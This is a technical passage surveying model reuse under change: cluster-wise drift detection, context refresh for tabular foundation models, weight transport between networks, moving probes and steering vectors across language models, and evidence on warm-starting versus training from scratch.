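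Drift detectors signal when to retrain. ADWIN, a common one, keeps a window of recent errors, lets it grow while the error rate is steady, and drops the older part when the rate changes significantly. One detector for the whole stream can miss a local change. If the error rate in a region with 10 per cent of the items jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. With 500 labelled items, the overall rise is about three standard errors, while the rise among the 50 items in the region is more than nine.

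Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, split the feature space into clusters and run a separate ADWIN detector in each. On five data sets, they compared this method with a model that never changes, retraining on a sliding window of recent data, a single detector, and two other ways of dividing up the features. The sliding window was often the most accurate and also the most computationally intensive. Cluster-wise detection reduced retraining effort by up to 75 per cent and stayed competitive in accuracy. The researchers created the streams from static tables and introduced drift cluster by cluster, which suits a detector that works by cluster. The method mainly saves computation, because a detector that monitors errors needs labels even when it never triggers retraining.

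A tabular foundation model is a large network, trained on many tables, that reads labelled rows as context and then predicts the classes of new rows. Adapting it means replacing the context rows while its weights stay fixed. In *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams*, Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied when to replace these rows and which new ones to use, on 12 difficult streams chosen from 80.

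Adding rows to the context lowered the error at first, then helped less, and could eventually raise the error as the older rows became unrepresentative. Refresh frequency affected the error more than context size did. Refreshing only when the errors rose gave poor accuracy. The proposed method, SAIL, groups the rows of each class into many small clusters and also refreshes the context when the relative sizes of these clusters change, which can happen before the errors rise. This was more accurate than refreshing at fixed intervals and used fewer resources.

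| Context | Accuracy | Reduction in rows | Reduction in prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows since the last detected change | 84.5% | none (median 2,650 rows) | none (120 ms per item) |
| One recent row per small cluster | 83.7% | 37% | 54% |
| The same, at most 2,000 rows | 83.5% | 60% | 80% |

These results strongly support using fresh data when labels are plentiful. SAIL rebuilds its context from at least 200 labelled rows, ten times the twenty labelled papers in the conference example. Neves and colleagues leave comparison with conventional online learners to future work, and neither they nor Cabrera Martin and colleagues include a transported classifier.

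When few items are labelled, there is little data for retraining and changes are harder to detect. In a batch of 1,000 items with 1 per cent labelled, a jump in the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent is only about two standard errors, so a detector strict enough to avoid frequent false alarms will usually need several batches to detect it. In the example of the flipped coefficient, plain reuse has by then corrected the sign on its own.

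## Does the idea extend to deep networks?

In a linear classifier, every weight belongs to a named feature and a named class. A deep network places layers of hidden units between the two, and training alone decides what each unit responds to. With one hidden layer the scores are

$$f(x)=V^\top\sigma(U^\top x).$$

$U$ has a row for each feature and a column for each hidden unit, $V$ has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each class, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as $\max(0,z)$, that acts on each unit separately. If $P$ is any permutation matrix, replacing $U$ by $UP$ and $V$ by $P^\top V$ reorders the hidden units and leaves every score unchanged. Two networks can therefore learn the same rule with their hidden units in different orders, so that unit 7 of one computes the same function as unit 31 of the other.

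In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) an image network on eight classification tasks. They then added the resulting weight changes, position by position, to a second network of identical shape that had learned from a different picture collection. The second network's average accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 60.6 per cent, while fine-tuning it directly gave 92.3 per cent.

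The rows of the first layer still correspond to input features and the columns of the last layer to classes, so the transport plans described so far apply at both ends of a network. In the layers between, one has to match units by their activations, the values they take for given inputs.

### Transporting the first layer

Ye and colleagues tested the first layer on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28 by 28 pixel pictures of ten kinds of clothing. They trained a four-layer network on the upper-left 20 by 20 pixels of 60,000 pictures, and it reached an accuracy of 0.871. The target task had only the bottom-right 20 by 20 pixels of five labelled pictures per class. The two windows overlap in a 12 by 12 square, so the target task keeps 144 of the 400 original inputs, loses 256 and gains 256.

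EMIT supplied the descriptions of the pixels, and the transport plan moved first-layer weights from old pixels to new ones. The columns of the weight matrix now stand for hidden units instead of classes. The other layers kept their old weights, which makes sense if each hidden unit still receives roughly the same signal as before from the transported first layer. Ye and colleagues then trained the whole network on the fifty pictures, penalizing each layer's distance from its prior.

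The old network, used unchanged, had an accuracy of 0.084, below the 0.1 expected from guessing. This is probably because each weight now multiplied a pixel eight rows lower and eight columns further right. Training from scratch gave 0.564, and using the transported prior gave 0.660.

A gain of nearly ten points from fifty labels is substantial, but the correspondence may not be the cause. The prior also contained the old weights of the 144 shared pixels and all the upper layers. The main paper gives no result for a prior that keeps those weights and sets the new pixels' weights to zero. That control beat the fixed transported prior on most of the nine linear data sets.

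### Transporting the last layer between classes

*Co-Transport for Class-Incremental Learning* works at the other end of the network. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive in groups, and after each group the network must sort items among all the classes so far, with only a few stored pictures of the old ones. The last-layer columns for new classes usually start as random numbers. Co-Transport computes them instead:

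1. It averages the network's last hidden layer over the pictures of each class, which gives a centre for every old and new class.
2. The cost of matching a new class to an old one is the squared distance between their centres.
3. The Sinkhorn iteration, with an entropy strength of 0.45, turns the costs into a plan.
4. Each new column is the sum of the old columns, weighted by the plan.

The sums need no rescaling, because the classifier divides every column by its length before using it.

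Because the row and column sums of the transport plan are fixed, every old class must contribute to some new class, even if no new class resembles it. With 50 old classes and 10 new ones, each new class must draw on at least five old ones. If there are as many new classes as old ones and the plan has little entropy, "tiger" may receive exactly the weight column of "cat". Every picture then gets the same score for both classes, and only training can separate them.

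During training, classifier columns are transported both from the old classes to the new ones and back. For the first five passes through the data, a loss keeps the network's predictions close to those of the old network with the transported columns attached. Another loss transports the new columns back to the old classes and penalises the result for predicting differently from the old network. The weight on this loss grows with the square of the fraction of training completed. The idea is that a network has not forgotten the old classes if its new columns can still be turned into a working classifier for them.

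The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, averaged over the stages at which groups of classes arrived. iCaRL, BiC and WA are earlier methods that also store old images.

| Method | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.3 | 38.0 | 25.8 | 16.5 |
| iCaRL | 66.1 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| BiC | 69.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
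| WA | 67.6 | 64.9 | 57.4 | 55.7 |
| Co-Transport | 69.6 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 63.0 |

Co-Transport leads by half a point with two groups and by about 3 points otherwise. Removing the parts one at a time showed that transport helps in both directions, but more from new classes back to old ones. All these runs shuffle the classes with the same random seed, so the 3-point lead may partly reflect a favourable class order.

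The most direct test of the transported weights came before any training on the new classes. With ten groups, the transported columns classified new pictures more accurately than assigning each picture to the nearest class centre, and accuracy rose with more old classes. Random columns scored 10 per cent, the rate for guessing among ten classes, so the test probably excluded the old classes as possible answers and could not reveal ties like the one between "tiger" and "cat".

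These experiments are evidence that class transport reduces forgetting. They use full labels for the new classes, so they provide little evidence about learning from a few labels.

### Matching hidden layers through shared inputs

Rinaldi and colleagues' own method, Theseus, transports a fine-tuning update between networks of different widths. It relies on being able to run the same picture through both networks, an advantage that the conference papers lacked. The networks' activations can then be compared item by item, like readings from two sets of sensors that run side by side for a week.

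For one layer, let $H_A$ hold the source network's activations on some pictures and $H_B$ the target network's, with one row for each position in each picture. Theseus looks for the matrix $R$ that best turns one into the other,

$$\min_R\ \|H_AR-H_B\|_F^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad RR^\top=I .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the singular value decomposition of $H_A^\top H_B$ is $L\Sigma N^\top$, the answer is $R=LN^\top$. Theseus solves it once for the layer's inputs and once for its outputs, and moves the update $\tau_A$, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, by

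$$\tau_B=R_{\text{out}}^\top\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}} .$$

The paper prints the transposes on the opposite factors, and its matrices then fit together only when the widths are equal.

An orthogonal matrix can have negative entries, so it can undo a reversed sign or a rotation, which a transport plan cannot. It also preserves the overall size of the update, so it avoids the shrinkage that averaging causes. The same matrix works for both activations and weights because the earlier rule for a linear change of features, $w'=(A^{-1})^\top w$, reduces to $w'=Aw$ when $A$ is orthogonal. The method still fails when a feature's unit of measurement changes, because an orthogonal matrix cannot stretch one coordinate and leave the others alone.

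The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight picture tasks.

| Transfer | Target network unchanged | With transported update | Target network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a wider network, 1,600 pictures for the matching | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 |
| Same shape, 20 pictures per class | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 |
| To a wider network with twice as many layers, 320 pictures | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 |

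Transport closes between a third and a half of the gap to full fine-tuning without training the target network. Padding the update with zeros to fit the wider network gave 58.5, slightly worse than no update, and a random update sent through the same maps gained less than half a point. So both the matching and the content of the update matter. The gains differ a lot between tasks. In the first row, accuracy rises by 20 points on handwritten digits and by less than one on car models. Rinaldi and colleagues also used labelled validation data to choose the strength of the added update, so the method needs some labels even though it needs no training.

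In their language experiment, they transported updates from the text model T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, froze the result, and trained a new linear classifier on top. The transported updates raised average accuracy from 57.9 to 79.9 per cent with 20 batches of data, and from 81.9 to 85.8 per cent with 100 batches. As in the linear case, reuse helps most when the new task has little data.

### Probes that move from one language model to another

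Linear classifiers also serve as probes on deep networks. A probe takes a language model's hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and scores whether, say, a text is positive. If someone replaces the language model, all the probe's features change at once, and the old and new features share no names. This is close to the 2013 classifier's problem, except that we can run both models on the same texts.

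Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit a linear map between the hidden states of two models on neutral text without labels. A probe $w_A$ for model A can score model B's state $h_B$ after the map from B to A has been applied:

$$w_A^\top(M_{B\to A}h_B+b)=(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)^\top h_B+\text{constant}.$$

The transported probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$, by the same identity that made transporting weights equal to transporting inputs. A steering vector, which people add to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour, uses the map in the other direction and becomes $M_{A\to B}\delta$. The two rules give different results when the models use different scales. If model B stores a quantity at ten times A's scale, a probe weight of 2 becomes 0.2, and a steering displacement of 2 becomes 20. The rules are the same when the map is orthogonal.

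Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured probes by AUROC, for which random guessing gives 0.5. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transported probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the transported one has between 0.88 and 0.93. Steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the probes did.

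Part of that difference comes from the measure, because the target's own probes are near the ceiling, which makes large losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the transported probes keep 65 to 79 per cent of the performance. The maps also explain less of the variance on texts about the concepts (13 to 47 per cent) than on the neutral texts they were fitted on (48 to 70 per cent).

In every pair, the target's own probe did better than the transported one, as one would expect when it has plenty of labels (1,000 reviews for sentiment). The transported probe used the target's labels only to choose the regularisation strength. Training from scratch overtakes it somewhere between zero and 1,000 labels, but the comparison does not show where.

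Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, got similar results between models of one family. On average over eight data sets, a probe moved from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Steering vectors for the response language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. They also moved sparse autoencoders, large layers that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of thousands. The transported weights can only use as many directions as the smaller model has dimensions, so they performed worse than a fully trained autoencoder. Further training that started from these weights needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to explain about 90 per cent of the variance. For small autoencoders, fitting the map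 took more computation than it saved.

Other teams have moved steering vectors between models with simple maps. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map between two models' output word vectors and steers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion. In most cases the trends resembled those of the original vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also moves vectors from small models to large ones, but it adds the map's constant offset to the steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the offset cancels when mapping a difference between two states, so including it adds the same unwanted term to every vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a rotation alone, fitted on some concepts and tested on others. It compares the result with random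 directions and with a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

### The old network as a starting point

People usually reuse a deep network by copying its weights and continuing training on the new data, with no penalty or correspondence. A network's loss has many minima, unlike that of a penalised linear classifier, so the starting weights can determine which minimum training reaches.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, isolated this effect by keeping the task and the data distribution the same. They trained classifiers on half of an image dataset until they fit that half, then on the whole dataset, and compared them with classifiers trained on the whole dataset from scratch. The table shows validation accuracy in per cent with the Adam optimiser.

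| Classifier | CIFAR-10, fresh | CIFAR-10, warm start | CIFAR-100, fresh | CIFAR-100, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | 78.0 | 74.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| Three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

The deep network lost 4 to 6 points of test accuracy when it started from weights trained on half the data instead of from scratch. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was hardly affected. The warm-started networks fit their training data just as well, but they generalised worse. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but the warm-started networks then took as long to train as networks trained from scratch.

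Their remedy multiplies every old weight by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a little noise. With a factor of 0.6, the networks did as well as those trained from scratch and took much less time to train. This resembles the shrunken prior $cW_0$, but the reason differs. Shrinking a linear prior limits the errors it carries, whereas Ash and Adams shrink weights that are right for their data. They do this because an over-confident network gets large gradients from the new pictures and almost none from the old.

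They also moved networks between different collections and varied the share of target data. Warm starts often helped when there were few target data and did worse than a fresh start when there were many. When the collections were very different, a fresh start could be better however much target data there was. Shrinking the old weights and adding noise did at least as well as the better of the two starts. In the Gaussian regression model, the number of target labels never changed which method was better, so that result does not carry over to networks that merely start from old weights.

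The benefit of reuse also depends on the length of training. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained object detectors on the 118,000 pictures of the COCO collection, starting either from random weights or from a network already trained to classify ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. After 180,000 steps, the pretrained detector led with an average precision of 40.3 against 36.8, but after 540,000 steps it scored 41.1 against 41.3. Stopping at the usual schedule would have made this head start look like a lasting advantage. Training from scratch caught up even with a tenth of the pictures, about 12,000, once they had retuned the settings to stop the pretrained model from overfitting. Rinaldi and colleagues found the same pattern with Theseus: a network with the transported update reached in 50 steps of fine-tuning what the ordinary one reached in 150, and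 then both arrived at similar results.

### Recent cases where a fresh network wins

*EMG-FM-Bench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine pretrained networks with the same architectures trained from random weights. The networks had to recognise movements in 19 data sets of electromyography, which records the electrical signals of muscles. Averaged over the data sets, fine-tuning the pretrained version gave higher accuracy than training from scratch for six networks and lower accuracy for three. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent for three of the networks that gained accuracy and all three that lost it.

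| Network | Pretrained and frozen, new last layer | Pretrained and fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT, small | 41.9 | 60.1 | 57.4 |
| MOMENT, base | 52.2 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Chronos-2, base | 29.4 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
| TimesFM | 29.4 | 37.9 | 31.6 |
| Lag-Llama | 21.6 | 38.0 | 42.6 |
| PatchTST | 20.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

The larger MOMENT network had useful features when frozen, but fine-tuning its weights lowered its score by 5 points, leaving it 10 points below the same network trained from scratch. Chronos-2 gained the most from pretraining, at 16 points. However, a MOMENT network trained from scratch scored slightly higher than the pretrained Chronos-2, so a comparison within one architecture can overstate the value of reuse to someone who can choose another architecture.

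*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) proves that copied weights can do harm even when the source network had ample, clean data. If the two tasks share only a weak signal, source training produces large weights that amplify noise in the target task. This parallels the linear case, where reusing an old weight does harm if it is more than twice the right size.

Reusing a large pretrained model does not always beat training from scratch. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) compares fine-tuned GPT-2 models with the same architectures trained from scratch to predict the next step in a process. Neither was consistently better. The smallest networks trained from scratch scored higher than the much larger fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen-3 models.

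Reuse can also beat training from scratch by a wide margin. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a network pretrained on several annotation tasks learned an unfamiliar shape-matching task to 69.5 per cent accuracy in 1,000 steps and 77.7 per cent in 5,000, while the network trained from scratch was still at 0. Given the results with object detectors, 5,000 steps is weak evidence that a fresh network could never learn the task, but reuse was clearly better within that many steps.

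Whether reuse beats training from scratch can depend on what one measures. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) trained speech models on 500 billion tokens, starting either from the text model Qwen3 or from random weights. The models started from random weights made fewer speech-recognition errors throughout, but never caught up with the reused models in knowledge of written language. Training was less stable for the reused models, though the paper notes that better settings might have fixed that.

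Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, studied when reuse beats training from scratch. They built language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters from smaller trained ones by multiplying the old weights by 0.4, filling the added rows and columns with zeros, and adding noise. This worked better than Net2Net, an older method that copies units so that the larger network starts with exactly the smaller one's outputs. So the larger network did not need to start out reproducing the smaller one's behaviour, and in these tests doing so gave worse results.

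The old weights helped less the more the network grew, and beyond some growth factor training from scratch worked as well. Doubling the number of parameters was the most reliable choice. The advantage of reuse also faded with longer training. It was clearest up to about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and according to the fitted curves, training from scratch does better with more training than that.

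The boundary is hard to predict for a new problem. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the half-then-whole experiment and found that shrinking the weights and adding noise helped a large network but gave smaller ones only marginal gains. Its own method of rescaling the weights during training did better. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) tries raising the learning rate again when new data arrive, so the network can overwrite its old features. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compared ways of continuing training as a data set grows, including mixing other weights into the old ones to different degrees, and found that the best choice varied by task. It recommends a small trial of the alternatives before the main run.
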